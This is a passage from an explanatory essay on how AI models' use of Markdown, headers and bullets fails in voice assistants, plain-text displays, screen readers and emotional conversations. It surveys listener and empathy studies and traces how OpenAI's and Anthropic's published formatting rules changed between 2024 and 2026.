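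Subtler problems are harder to find by reading the rubric. A criterion such as "well organised" looks harmless, and a grader's tendency to give credit for a bold label doesn't appear in the rubric. Nobody will read 130,000 checklists one by one, though a search for words such as "headings" and "bullet" would find the obvious cases. Deleting all of them would be a mistake, because an installation guide should have numbered steps. The criterion needs to depend on the question, which makes it harder to write and check.

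Developers have to read the rubrics as well as test them. Liu and Wang first trained a model to write rubrics, then trained it further by rewarding rubrics that gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. After the second stage, the rubrics had fewer firm requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and more generic qualities, such as accuracy. On instruction-following prompts, their agreement with rubrics written by experts fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on a 100-point scale. They still picked the preferred answer on those prompts about as often as before, so a developer who checked only this would not have known that the criteria had become vaguer.

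## What goes wrong in voice and plain-text settings?

A model that learned formatting from answers people read on a web page may also use headers and bullets in voice assistants, text messages and other places that can't show them.

### From Markdown to speech

Suppose someone asks a kitchen speaker at noon whether they can still cook a frozen chicken for dinner. The language model writes:

> ```text
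> ### Thawing a chicken
>
> | Method | Time |
> |---|---|
> | Fridge | 24+ hrs |
> | Cold water | 2–3 hrs |
>
> 1. **Seal** the chicken in a leakproof bag.
> 2. **Submerge** it, changing the water every 30 min.
> 3. **Cook** it immediately.
>
> See the [thawing guide](thawing-guide.html).
> ```

In the most common kind of voice system, called a cascade, one program transcribes the question, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. If the reply contains Markdown, the speech program may read out the symbols, another program may strip them first, or a model may rewrite the whole answer. The table shows what the user might hear in each case.

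| Part | Read literally | Symbols stripped | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | "Hash hash hash thawing a chicken" | "Thawing a chicken" | Left out |
| Table | "Vertical bar method vertical bar time" | "Method time fridge twenty-four plus hours cold water two three hours" | "Use cold water, because the fridge would take at least a day" |
| Numbered step with bold | "One. Asterisk asterisk seal asterisk asterisk the chicken" | "Seal the chicken" | "First, seal the chicken" |
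| Link | The text, then the file name | "See the thawing guide" | Left out, or an offer to send it |

The result depends heavily on the speech program. *Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) notes that these programs vary a lot in how they prepare text, and that lightweight ones tend to prepare it less.

Stripping the symbols is quick and gets rid of the asterisks, but it can't supply what the answer never said. The stripped version doesn't tell the user whether dinner is still possible. It also loses the layout that connected "cold water" with "2–3 hrs". On a screen, the user could look back from step 2 to the table to see how long the chicken should stay in the water. A listener has to remember. A version written for speech would be easier to follow:

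> Yes, if you start soon and use cold water, because the fridge would take at least a day. The chicken needs two to three hours in cold water, sealed in a leakproof bag. You'll need to change the water every half hour and cook the chicken as soon as it thaws.

*Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) uses a model to rewrite written answers as training data for spoken dialogue. It instructs the model to remove all Markdown, replace lists with words such as "First", "Next" and "Finally", and reject material such as code and rigid data tables. These ordering words suit the steps for thawing a chicken, but they wouldn't help much with the wilting basil. "First, daily watering keeps the soil wet. Next, roots need air" still doesn't explain why the plant is wilting.

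*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns multiple-choice options into sentences of the form "Option A suggests..., while Option B argues...". The listener knows from "while" to compare the two.

Some habits that waste a reader's time can also make sense in speech. The rewriting instructions in *MOSS-Speech* (2025) allow light repetition, such as a sentence starting "In short", which may help a listener, who can't reread. They also put the reasoning before the answer when the question is complex. That seems a worse idea for the chicken question, since the user would have to hear the thawing times before the "yes".

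### What listeners notice

*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared how people judge answers when they read them and when they hear them. People rated GPT-4's answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 2, either as text or as audio. Three people rated each spoken answer.

Relevance, helpfulness and correctness scored about the same in text and audio. Scores were lower in audio for length (1.44, against 1.70 in text), amount of information (1.59 against 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 against 1.84). When listeners marked an answer down for its length or amount of information, they nearly always thought there was too much. The study didn't compare a list with prose of the same length, so it can't show how much of the drop came from formatting.

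Cho and colleagues then wrote a prompt based partly on advice for radio journalists. They instructed the model to use simple sentences without parentheses or lists. If a task had many steps, the model was to give the first three to five and ask whether the user was ready for more. The prompt cut GPT-4 Turbo's average answer from 182 words to 37, or from over a minute of speech to about 15 seconds at 150 words a minute. The average number of characters that can't be spoken fell from 35 to less than one. Listeners liked answers from the prompted versions at least as much as the originals in 88.3% of comparisons.

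Brevity was only part of what listeners liked. The same researchers collected preferences for 20,000 pairs of spoken answers and used them to train two smaller models. The best trained version of Falcon, one of the two, gave slightly longer answers than the original model.

In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that removing most of the symbols may not be enough. Their model took in speech and replied in written Japanese. A prompt asking for spoken style cut the average reply from 326 words to 66, and the share of characters that can't be spoken from 13.46% to 3.69%. But the average score on a five-point scale rose only from 2.91 to 2.94. Preference training alone raised it to 2.97, and combining the training with the prompt raised it to 3.44.

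The researchers suspect that the prompt alone made some answers too short. A language model scored the answers, and it was instructed to give a correct answer a 3 if it had bullets, Markdown or web addresses. The test had only 34 questions, so the small differences may mean little.

Thonet and colleagues built a coffee-shop assistant from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and asked 14 people to listen to spoken answers to 20 questions and rate them from 0 to 100. Reference answers written for speech averaged 94.7. The best of the trained versions averaged 68.3, and the version with only a prompt averaged 51.4. A larger model might follow the prompt better.

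One of their examples shows why it is risky to judge speech by counting symbols. When a customer asked the price of a slice of banana bread, the prompted model wrote "$3.45". The best trained version wrote "three point forty-five dollars", which has no symbols but is an odd way to say a price. The researchers' automatic score is based on patterns such as symbols, abbreviations and compact prices, so it could easily miss this. The score agreed well with the listeners overall, but the study tested prices and abbreviations more than lists.

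A separate rewriting step scored slightly higher on the automatic evaluation (4.92 out of 5, against 4.73 for the best trained version), but it increased the average time to generate a reply from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds.

The delay may be worth it for hard questions. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on college science problems. It got 55.6% right when it could write out its reasoning, but 34.5% when prompted for a concise answer suited to speech. When the model reasoned in writing and a second, smaller model turned the result into speech, accuracy was 53.3%, and on school maths problems the average reply fell from 175 words to 44.

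When the second model rewrote the completed reasoning on the science problems, listeners' average rating for conciseness rose from 3.10 to 4.02 out of 5. Their rating for ease of understanding rose only from 3.75 to 3.82, which could easily be chance with just 20 examples. These studies relied mainly on ratings and didn't test whether listeners could use what they had heard, so we don't know how many people would thaw the chicken correctly after hearing each version.

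### Do systems that generate audio directly avoid the problem?

Some newer systems take in speech and produce speech without first writing a complete text answer. Their answers can still sound like Markdown being read aloud.

One reason is that their training answers often start as text, so a system could learn to speak in lists unless that text is written to be spoken. The instructions for writing replies in *UltraVoice* (2025), a collection of spoken conversations, forbid parentheses and ordered lists, require numbers to be written as words, and limit each reply to 15 to 30 seconds of speech. That is about 40 to 75 words, and the spoken chicken answer has 51.

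Woo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Omni, which generates speech directly. Its replies to school maths problems averaged fewer than one unspeakable character but 102 words, more than twice as many as in the rewritten answers.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated customer service calls. It compared seven cascades, two hybrid systems and three systems that turn speech directly into speech. The direct systems were much better at speaking at the right moment, averaging 0.82 to 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.58 for the cascades. There was no comparable gap in conciseness, which was scored by a language model whose scores agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. Generating speech directly seems to help with timing more than with overlong answers.

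Li and colleagues tested how naturally five direct systems spoke. The best, GPT-4o Audio, averaged 68.8 out of 100 on everyday tasks and 58.2 on harder ones. Some smaller systems did much worse on maths, where the researchers say models often fell back on "mechanical recitation". An AI judge gave the lowest mark to any wrong answer, however natural it sounded, so the maths scores also reflect mistakes. OpenAI and others have since released audio models that may do better.

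### OpenAI's voice rules and the First World War

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec has separate guidelines for voice. OpenAI distinguishes a standard mode, in which another program reads the model's text aloud, from an advanced mode, in which the model produces audio itself. A system message specifies the mode. In both modes, answers should be conversational and a reasonable length for speech.

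Answers can still be long. In one example, the user asks for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, and the approved answer runs to several paragraphs. It starts with nationalism, which encouraged aggression and a race for colonies, and explains how growing armies made the tension worse. It then describes alliances that were meant to deter attacks but could spread a small dispute. It gets to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand only after that, with a sentence that begins "So the preconditions for armed conflict were already there".

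A written answer might put the same causes under separate headings, but the spoken version has to connect them, so the listener learns why one assassination led to a war across Europe. The rejected answer is also prose, but it names the causes in a few sentences. OpenAI faults it for ignoring the request for detail.

In another example, someone planning a 30th birthday party asks what to consider. The rejected answer has seven bullets, from the venue to "Memories". The approved answer mentions a few considerations and asks whether the user wants a detailed list or help with something specific. OpenAI says the rejected answer overloads the user with detail, so giving the same seven points as a paragraph would presumably fail too.

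The answer about the war ends by offering to go deeper into any of the causes. Such offers are often made out of habit in text, but in speech they let the assistant stop before the listener has heard too much. A follow-up can still be pointless, and OpenAI rejects an answer comparing humans and chimpanzees partly because it ends by asking what the user likes best about chimpanzees.

### Text displays that don't render Markdown

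The problem is simpler on a plain-text display, because the reader can see the symbols and usually work out what they mean. A short list with hyphens is still readable in a text message. A Markdown table is much harder to read, especially on a narrow phone screen that breaks each row across several lines.

A standard text message (SMS) holds 160 characters, but a single character outside the basic set, such as a round bullet or an em dash, reduces the limit to 70. Longer messages are then split into more parts, and the business sending them may pay for each part.

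Other applications have their own notation. WhatsApp and Slack's traditional message format use one asterisk on each side of a phrase to make it bold, so Markdown's double asterisks can leave stray asterisks on the screen. A plain-text email shows the Markdown symbols. An HTML email ignores ordinary line breaks, so an unconverted Markdown list may collapse into one paragraph.

Markdown symbols can cause errors when a program acts on the text. Markdown uses backticks to mark code, but a Unix terminal runs the command inside them and uses its output, so someone who copies a command with its backticks could run something they didn't intend. Git, which programmers use to record changes to code, normally removes any line starting with a number sign when someone writes the description of a change in an editor, because it treats the line as a comment. Markdown headers also start with a number sign,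 so if an assistant includes them in a draft of that description, they disappear from the saved version.

The right format for a code comment depends on the language. Rust's documentation tool renders Markdown, so a list may be appropriate in a Rust documentation comment, while Java's traditional documentation comments use HTML. Form fields are stricter, and one that accepts only numbers may reject `**42**`. OpenAI notes that an application that consumes the model's output typically needs a precise format.

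Developers can prevent many of these failures by telling the model where its reply will appear. For example, a developer could write, "Your reply will be sent as a text message. Use plain sentences and no more than 300 characters." This should work better than "no Markdown" alone, because the model can also infer that a table without its symbols would be hard to read.

### Screen readers

The advice for voice assistants does not suit screen readers, the programs that blind people use to hear or feel what is on a screen. Both can turn text into speech, but a screen reader also lets its user move around the page.

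If an application renders a Markdown header as a proper HTML heading, a screen reader user can press a key to jump to it. The screen reader can also announce that a list has five items and let the user skip it. In a table, it can repeat the column names as the user moves from cell to cell. Someone looking for one warning in a long answer may find it much faster this way than in continuous prose. Removing all headings and lists to help blind users could therefore make long answers harder for them to use.

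When Markdown isn't rendered, a screen reader treats three number signs in front of a phrase as ordinary text, so the user can't jump to the phrase as a heading. Depending on their punctuation settings, they may also hear the number signs. If an application enlarges text to look like a heading but doesn't mark it as one in the code, only sighted readers benefit.

Unneeded headings still slow down a user who jumps from heading to heading. If every short reply in a conversation has four, that user has to pass all of them to find the answer they want. As with sighted readers, headings are useful only when the material has parts that someone would want to find separately.

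Cho and colleagues point out that some blind people and people who can't read also depend on voice assistants. They need answers written for listening when they use a voice assistant, and proper headings when they use a screen reader.

### What the application hasn't told the model

Most of these failures happen because the model has no information about where its answer will appear. OpenAI acknowledges that when developers build on its API, the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is a separate end user, or how its output relates to what that person sees.

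The October 2025 edition no longer lists the "interactive" setting from the 2024 draft, only a maximum length. A model's settings could therefore specify that an answer is limited to 1,024 tokens, but not that a speech program will read it aloud. A developer who builds a telephone service on the API has to say so in the instructions.

The conversation sometimes contains clues about how the answer will be used. A user who says they are driving probably wants a short answer they can listen to, and a user who asks for a commit message needs plain text. Without such clues, short paragraphs are the safest guess because people can read them on almost any display and follow them by ear. That guess will sometimes be wrong. For example, someone comparing four phones in an app that renders tables would get a paragraph when a table would be more useful.

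## What goes wrong in casual and emotional conversations?

Headers and bullets can be wrong for a conversation even when they display correctly. People mostly see headed lists in manuals, leaflets and reports, which organisations write for many readers, and friends rarely send them to each other. If someone confides in an assistant and gets a headed list back, the layout suggests that the assistant treated the message as a request for a report.

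People also want different things from an assistant in different settings. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred wellbeing chatbots with relatively high empathy and coding chatbots with relatively little human-like personality. A list can look efficient in an answer about code but cold in a reply to a message about a divorce.

### Two replies to a bereavement

Suppose a user writes, "My dad died this morning. I keep picking up my phone to call him." An assistant might reply:

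> ### Coping with the loss of a parent
>
> I'm sorry for your loss. Here are some strategies that may help:
>
> - **Allow yourself to grieve:** There is no right way to feel.
> - **Lean on others:** Reach out to friends and family.
> - **Look after yourself:** Try to eat, sleep and exercise.
> - **Honour his memory:** Consider making a photo album.
> - **Seek professional help:** A grief counsellor can offer support.
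>
> **Remember:** Healing takes time. Would you like a checklist for the funeral?

Or like this:

> I'm so sorry. It's only been a few hours, so of course you still reach for the phone. What would you have told him? You don't have to answer, and we can talk about something else if it's easier.

Both replies express sympathy, but the first puts it under a header that replaces "my dad" with "a parent", and moves to advice after one sentence. The second keeps to what the user said about the phone and gives no advice, because the user didn't ask for any.

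The first reply makes five suggestions. The photo album certainly doesn't apply on the day of the death, and someone whose father died that morning would have to work out which of the others do. The reply's ending also leaves the user little room to respond, because "Healing takes time" sounds like a conclusion and the only question is about the funeral. A user who wanted to talk about their father would have to change the subject. The second reply asks something only this user can answer, and lets them decline.

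Without its markup, the first reply would be a paragraph of five suggestions followed by the same offer, so Anthropic's 2025 rule against lists in empathetic conversations would fix its appearance without making it much kinder. But the markup probably contributed to the problem, because a list with one item looks unfinished, which encourages a writer to add more.

Markup alone can also spoil a good reply. If the second reply began with a bullet labelled "**Condolences:**", the words "I'm so sorry" would read like an entry on a form.

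### A grounded teenager and a Sunday evening

The "Be warm" section of OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 gives two examples of approved replies to people who are unhappy about something minor, each three sentences of prose. In the first, a teenager complains that their parents grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late. The assistant agrees that this feels harsh, mentions that such stories tend to become funny later, and asks if anything could make the time indoors less unbearable. In the second, someone is dreading Monday on a Sunday night. The assistant suggests having a small thing to look forward to, such as a good coffee or a playlist, and asks if anything in the coming week appeals to them.

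The four rejected replies are also short prose without headers or bullets, so the examples are about tone rather than markup. One lectures the teenager about responsibility, and another suggests sneaking out of the window. For the Sunday message, OpenAI rejects one reply as hyperbolic and another as not subtle. Both offer about three ideas for improving Monday, while the approved reply offers one idea with two examples. OpenAI doesn't mention this difference, but it may partly explain why the approved reply sounds calmer.

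In another example from the same edition, the user's father died a year ago, they are still having a hard time, and their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The approved reply sympathises, then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or a project in the father's memory, and finally offers to listen. The suggestions resemble those in the bulleted reply above, but they suit this user better because a year has passed and the user has described a problem that a support group might help with. Even so, someone who mainly wanted to talk about their father might have preferred the offer to listen to come first.

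### What researchers have measured in supportive replies

AI replies to people in distress often follow a template that readers tend to like. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, asked three models and 27 people with a background in psychology or a related field to answer 101 Reddit posts about relationships, work, travel and mental health. Raters labelled the phrases in each reply with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation (reassuring someone that their feelings are normal) or advice.

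The typical AI reply began by paraphrasing the post and validating the writer's feelings. It then alternated between practical material such as advice and information, and more encouragement. This pattern matched 83–90% of the AI replies and 40% of the human ones. In a second study, with three newer models and 1,000 posts, it matched 60–83% of the AI replies and 6% of popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

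Some of that last gap may come from how the researchers defined the pattern, which doesn't include questions, offers of help or stories from the writer's own life. Such stories appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments. An AI has no comparable experience to share, so a reply without a story isn't necessarily formulaic.

In the first study, 500 other people rated the replies without knowing who had written them. The three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71. This is evidence that a template doesn't always make a reply seem cold. But each person rated only four to eight replies, all to posts by strangers. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people may not notice the template until they have seen it several times, which their study couldn't test.

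The researchers also didn't count headers or bullets, but they include one example. A Reddit user had described rage and self-harm while playing a video game. GPT-4 Turbo replied with six numbered strategies, each with a bold label, from "Set Limits" to "Professional Help". It had been told to answer as a peer supporter in no more than 150 words, but the reply was about twice that long.

Therapists write very differently from chatbots. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots from May 2024 responded to the same two scripted conversations. One was about a conflict between a girlfriend and the user's parents, and the other was about depression and moved on to suicidal thoughts. The table shows averages.

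| Measure | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Requests to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The therapists also read conversations with three of the chatbots. They found the shorter replies more conversational and thought the longer ones sounded like a textbook. Most described therapy as "inquiry rather than advice", and they objected to generic tips from a chatbot that knew almost nothing about the person.

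Neither study shows how many suggestions a typical reply contains. Scholich and colleagues coded whole messages, so a message with eight tips probably counted as one suggestion. Gueorguieva and colleagues merged consecutive pieces of advice into one.

Young readers can be much more favourable to structure. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026), 31 professionals and 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 compared pairs of answers to questions that young people had sent to a public advice service. GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair and a professional wrote the other, and the readers didn't know which was which. Overall, 52% of the young people favoured GPT-4's answers and 19% favoured the professionals'. One young reader praised an answer's bullet points because they gave a clearer overview and made it unnecessary to search the text.

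The professionals had no clear preference, but 23% of them criticised a GPT-4 answer as too factual, compared with 6% for the human answers. Among the young people, the figures were 9% and 4%.

The setting may explain some of the enthusiasm for structure. People sent these questions to an advice service, so they were roughly asking for an organised answer. The researchers also excluded sensitive topics such as suicidal thoughts, and the people who judged the answers hadn't asked the questions. Norwegian rules typically prevent the service's professionals from giving individual health recommendations, so GPT-4's answers may have won because they gave more specific advice.

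### Does any study isolate the format?

None of these studies isolates the effect of format. In the comparison with therapists, the chatbots wrote more and gave more advice and reassurance, so a therapist who disliked a reply could have been reacting to any of these differences. The Norwegian readers also compared answers that differed in both content and layout.

Other recent studies have similar limits. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people rated support for victims of verbal harassment. They gave AI replies an average of 4.95 for taking the person's perspective, compared with 4.23 for human experts and 4.11 for non-experts, but the AI replies also proposed a wider range of ways to cope. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) told its chatbot to keep every message to one paragraph. This keeps format from confusing the comparison, but the results can't show how a list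 would have affected the support.

It is hard to change one feature of a reply without changing others. In an experiment that wasn't about distress, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an assistant's warmth and its use of the user's personal context. The answers' length and readability also changed, partly because the bullet points got longer, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't separate these effects.

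The paired test by Zhang and colleagues isolated markup, but its judges were AI models. No published study seems to have given people in distress the same supportive words with and without bullets. The claim that a list feels cold to a grieving person therefore relies on therapists' opinions about whole replies and on common knowledge of how friends write to each other.

### Summaries and closing offers in casual chat

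In casual conversation, each message affects what the other person can easily say next. If someone mentions that their train was late again and the assistant ends with a summary of the causes of railway delays, the user has little to reply to. If it ends with "Would you like tips for a smoother commute?", the user has to accept or refuse a task when they may only have wanted to grumble. One offer does little harm, but after several, the assistant is choosing the subject. Models add formulaic closings almost regardless of the question, so a user who chats often will see many of them.

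Under OpenAI's October 2025 edition, the model should not end a conversation with phrases such as "Enjoy!" unless the user has signalled that it is over. Its questions should be relevant and specific, not merely a way to keep the user talking. In one example, a user says a friend is throwing a pizza-making party that night. The approved reply is to ask if they are making the pizzas from scratch. The rejected one is to call the party a great way to combine a group activity with dinner, which mostly repeats what the user said, and then ask what kind of pizza they enjoy.

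Both replies end with a question, so you couldn't distinguish them with a rule that required or banned closing questions. The approved question follows from the party, while the rejected one would fit any conversation about pizza.

A closing question can also be useful after advice. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people's emotional-support chats with AI, the chatbots often asked users what they thought of the advice they had just received. One therapist in the study by Scholich and colleagues wanted chatbots to do this more, by presenting some options and asking for the person's thoughts. Such a question lets the user reject the advice, whereas an offer of a funeral checklist only proposes more advice.

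### When someone in distress needs a list

Suppose the bereaved user had written, "My dad just died at home. I'm alone with him and I don't know who to call." A numbered list would now be a good choice:

> I'm so sorry. There are only two calls to make right now. The first is to his hospice team, or to emergency services if he didn't have one. The second is to someone who can come and be with you. The funeral and the paperwork can wait.

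This user has asked what to do, and the order matters. Someone in shock may forget the second step while making the first call, and the numbers make it easy to find again. A short list may also calm a person who feels that everything needs doing at once. Adding five more steps about death certificates and bank accounts would remove much of this benefit.

The therapists in the study by Scholich and colleagues also wanted a different style in an emergency. They normally avoid telling clients what to do, but become directive when someone's life may be at risk. One therapist wanted the instruction to call 911 to be "probably the first sentence", because a person under high stress won't read a long text. Only three of the seven chatbots gave the suicidal user a specific number to call, and two of those gave it two messages after the user mentioned suicide.

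In that conversation, the therapists ranked ChatGPT above the companion apps Pi and Replika, although they generally found the companions more conversational. They may value clear guidance more than a friendly style in a crisis. But the replies also gave different advice, so the ranking isn't evidence that lists themselves helped.

Advice is often welcome in less urgent conversations too. In *Generative Confidants*, AI gave advice to 12 participants, 11 of whom had explicitly asked for it. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, describes users who valued how ChatGPT could break a complicated personal problem into clear steps when they didn't know where to begin. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) counted practical help as part of empathy.

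To make replies less predictable, *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) instructs a support model not to validate, tell a story, advise and close in the same order every time. Sometimes the model should give the advice first or simply stop. This could make the template less noticeable, but a reply with a different structure won't necessarily suit the person who receives it.

The instructions in *MindTailor* (2026) depend more on the person. They call for minimal advice when someone wants to be heard, practical suggestions when someone needs advice, and a shorter, grounding reply when someone is very distressed. They still require every reply to validate the person's feelings and end warmly, so part of the template remains.

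It can be hard to tell which of these a person needs. "I don't know what to do" may be a question about phone calls or a way of saying that life makes no sense without him. The user can easily correct a wrong guess that is two sentences long, but may not bother if it comes with a header, five bullets and an offer of more help.

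## How have published specifications and system prompts changed their formatting rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions on when their models should use lists, headers and bold text, and both have changed them considerably since 2024. The earlier rules mostly set the format in advance, while the newer ones leave more of the decision to the model.

OpenAI's Model Spec covers its models wherever they run, including in applications that other companies build, so OpenAI has to decide which notation a model should use when nobody has said how the text will be displayed. Anthropic's published system prompts apply only to Claude's own web and mobile apps. Anthropic knows how text will appear there and can concentrate on whether a list suits the conversation.

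### One switch for several habits

OpenAI (2024) divided the principles in its first draft into objectives, rules and defaults. Objectives were broad aims, such as helping the user. Rules couldn't be overridden and were mainly for safety and legality. Formatting came under defaults, which developers and users could change.

The draft's "interactive" setting controlled more than Markdown. When it was on, the model would ask clarifying questions and put code in a code block even if the reply contained nothing else. OpenAI also encouraged follow-up questions, such as whether the user's problem was solved or whether they wanted more detail. These resemble the closing offers that people now complain about. When the setting was off, the model would go ahead even if the request was somewhat ambiguous.

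A single switch works if every application is either a chat window or a program that processes the output. A text-message service is neither, because a person can answer its clarifying questions but it can't display headers. In a tool that turns notes into web pages, headers are useful and clarifying questions are not. OpenAI let developers override any part of the setting with a further instruction, but a developer who has to do that gains little from having it.

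Even in an ordinary chat window, the setting did not depend on the question. Someone asking how to assemble a shelf and someone asking how to get to a 7:30 concert would both get the Markdown default.

OpenAI also explained why it wanted defaults. It thought that working out the best style from the general aim of being helpful, though possible in principle, was hard in practice and unrealistic for a model to do for each request. It also thought that users benefit when default behaviour stays stable over time.

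When OpenAI published the draft, it had not yet used it in that form, so its models' formatting at the time is not evidence of how well the setting would have worked.

### Markdown unless somebody objects

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI announced a public repository for new versions of the document and said it would no longer write a blog post about every update. Readers may have to compare versions themselves to see what has changed.

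By April 2025, Markdown "unless otherwise specified" had replaced the interactive setting, and OpenAI (2025) kept that wording in the October edition. The Markdown section is almost entirely about notation. It lists the features a model can use, from headings to strikethrough, and explains how to write formulas, but gives no advice on when a heading would help. In its only example, a user asks for the derivative of x², and the answer is a sentence with a formula.

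That advice is in another section, "Be clear and direct", where OpenAI says to use formatting judiciously "to aid the user in scanning the response". Scanning suits someone looking up a phone's battery life, but not someone who wants to know why their basil is wilting.

Users and developers can override the October edition's Markdown default without explicitly asking for another format, though the phrase "unless otherwise specified" suggests they can't. The default is a guideline, the lowest of the edition's five levels of authority, and an implied instruction is enough to override a guideline. OpenAI's example is a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, a user who complains that asterisks keep appearing on their screen has overridden the Markdown default.

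A section called "Have conversational sense" takes priority over the Markdown default, because only an explicit instruction can override it. In it, OpenAI asks for longer answers when the topic is complicated or someone wants step-by-step advice, and for shorter, more conversational ones when someone wants to chat or has a simple factual question. OpenAI's ranking therefore doesn't support answering small talk with a long list under headings.

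Some of OpenAI's guidance on layout appears only in its examples. In one, a user who has been drawing for a while is still bad at faces. The approved reply suggests practising one feature at a time and studying basic proportions. It gives this advice in four paragraphs of prose rather than bullets, which leaves room to explain how studies of eyes and noses help with a whole face. OpenAI's comment on the reply doesn't mention the layout.

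The same edition discourages the model from repeating much of the user's request or anything it has already told the user. A strict reading would rule out the header that restates the concert question and the summary of the bullets beneath it.

Some guidance became outdated as the models changed. The October 2025 edition made an exception for models that can't reason privately before they answer: their replies to hard problems could look more like an inner monologue than a polished solution, because avoiding errors mattered more than answering directly. OpenAI announced in its August 18, 2026 release notes that it had removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", which probably included this exception.

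### Anthropic's ban on bullets

Anthropic's formatting rules were much stricter in 2025. Claude's system prompt ruled out lists in casual, empathetic and advice-driven conversations, and required reports to be in prose, which should "never include bullets".

A ban has advantages when a model already has a strong habit. The model doesn't have to interpret "never" as it would "judiciously", and anyone can easily see whether it has complied.

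Suppose someone has inspected a house before buying it and asks Claude to turn their notes into a report. They found 19 defects, from a cracked tile to a loose handrail, and a builder will use the report to price each repair and tick it off. The defects are parallel items, so the builder could find each one more easily in a list than in paragraphs.

The ban causes under-formatting here for much the same reason that the original habit causes over-formatting. Both let the type of request determine the layout regardless of content, so a model that used to put bullets in every report now puts them in none.

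The ban could still have been an improvement. Suppose 30 of 100 requested reports need bullets. A model that adds bullets to 90 reports, including all 30 that need them, formats 60 incorrectly. Under a complete ban, it would format only 30 incorrectly, all because of the ban. A model that chose the format case by case would do better than the ban only if it got fewer than 30 reports wrong.

These numbers are invented, and every error counts equally in them, even though a missing list of safety checks could do more harm than needless bullets in a book report. But they show why the best rule depends partly on the model. A ban may be the best option for a model with poor judgement, yet cause most of the remaining errors once that judgement improves.

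### Conditions for using a list

In its September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic allows lists when the content is "multifaceted enough". It also tells Claude to keep formatting to a minimum, to use none in emotional conversations and never to use bullets when declining a task.

The condition is better than the 2025 ban because it depends on the content. The house report would easily qualify, so the builder could have a list.

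However, content can be multifaceted without being suitable for a list. A model could reasonably classify the answer to either the basil or the concert question as multifaceted and produce the same bad list. The request for minimum formatting should help, since both answers are clear in prose. A more precise condition for using a list would be that each item makes sense without the others.

The prompt also gives a reason for dropping formatting in emotional conversations, which can help a model handle cases the rule's author didn't anticipate. Under a bare rule against lists, someone who needs to know who to call after a death at home wouldn't get numbered steps. A model given the reason can assess whether the rule applies, though it may still decide wrongly.

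The rule against bullets when Claude declines a task is still a ban, but it is much narrower than the 2025 ban on bullets in reports. A refusal is usually short, so writing it in sentences does little harm. This might occasionally be inconvenient, for example if Claude declines to recommend a dose of medicine and gives three telephone numbers instead, but the numbers are still easy enough to find in a short paragraph. Reports vary far more in length and content, so banning bullets in them was riskier.

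### OpenAI retires its style guidance

OpenAI announced the next major revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it wrote that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions "don't explicitly address" as they get smarter. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision "retires most detailed style guidance" and adjusts some of the model's default behaviour.

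OpenAI wants the model to infer each user's preferences. Infobae reports that the company argues these preferences vary by language and culture as well as from person to person.

thezvi, who compared the two editions, found that the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" had gone. OpenAI's release note doesn't name the retired sections or mention Markdown, so it doesn't settle whether Markdown is still the default.

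OpenAI kept some firmer standards, including objectivity. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but according to Infobae, the model should not adopt one just because it infers that the person wants to hear it. For style, however, OpenAI wants the model to adapt to inferred preferences.

This treats style as mostly a matter of taste, which is reasonable for emojis or a chatty tone. But layout can also affect whether readers understand the answer, even if they like bullets. thezvi makes a similar objection to the removal of "Love humanity", which he doesn't consider a stylistic preference.

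The revision adds a section called "Consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. In thezvi's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request. That is good advice for formatting, because someone who asked for a bulleted packing list last week did not ask for bullets in a conversation about a bereavement.

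In another example from the revision, a user comparing job offers has previously told the model that they want predictable hours. The model can use this priority if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Doing the same for formatting could be tiresome, because a sentence like "I've used a table since you usually like them, but I can rewrite this as prose" adds another closing offer. It is also unnecessary, since the user can already see the table and ask for something else.

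Observers disagree about whether the revision brings OpenAI closer to Anthropic, whose constitution sets out general principles to guide Claude. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the revision as echoing that approach. thezvi thinks the difference may have widened, because the Model Spec still sets rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. On formatting, at least, both companies now rely less on fixed rules and more on the model's judgement.

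### What users and developers lose when rules become judgement

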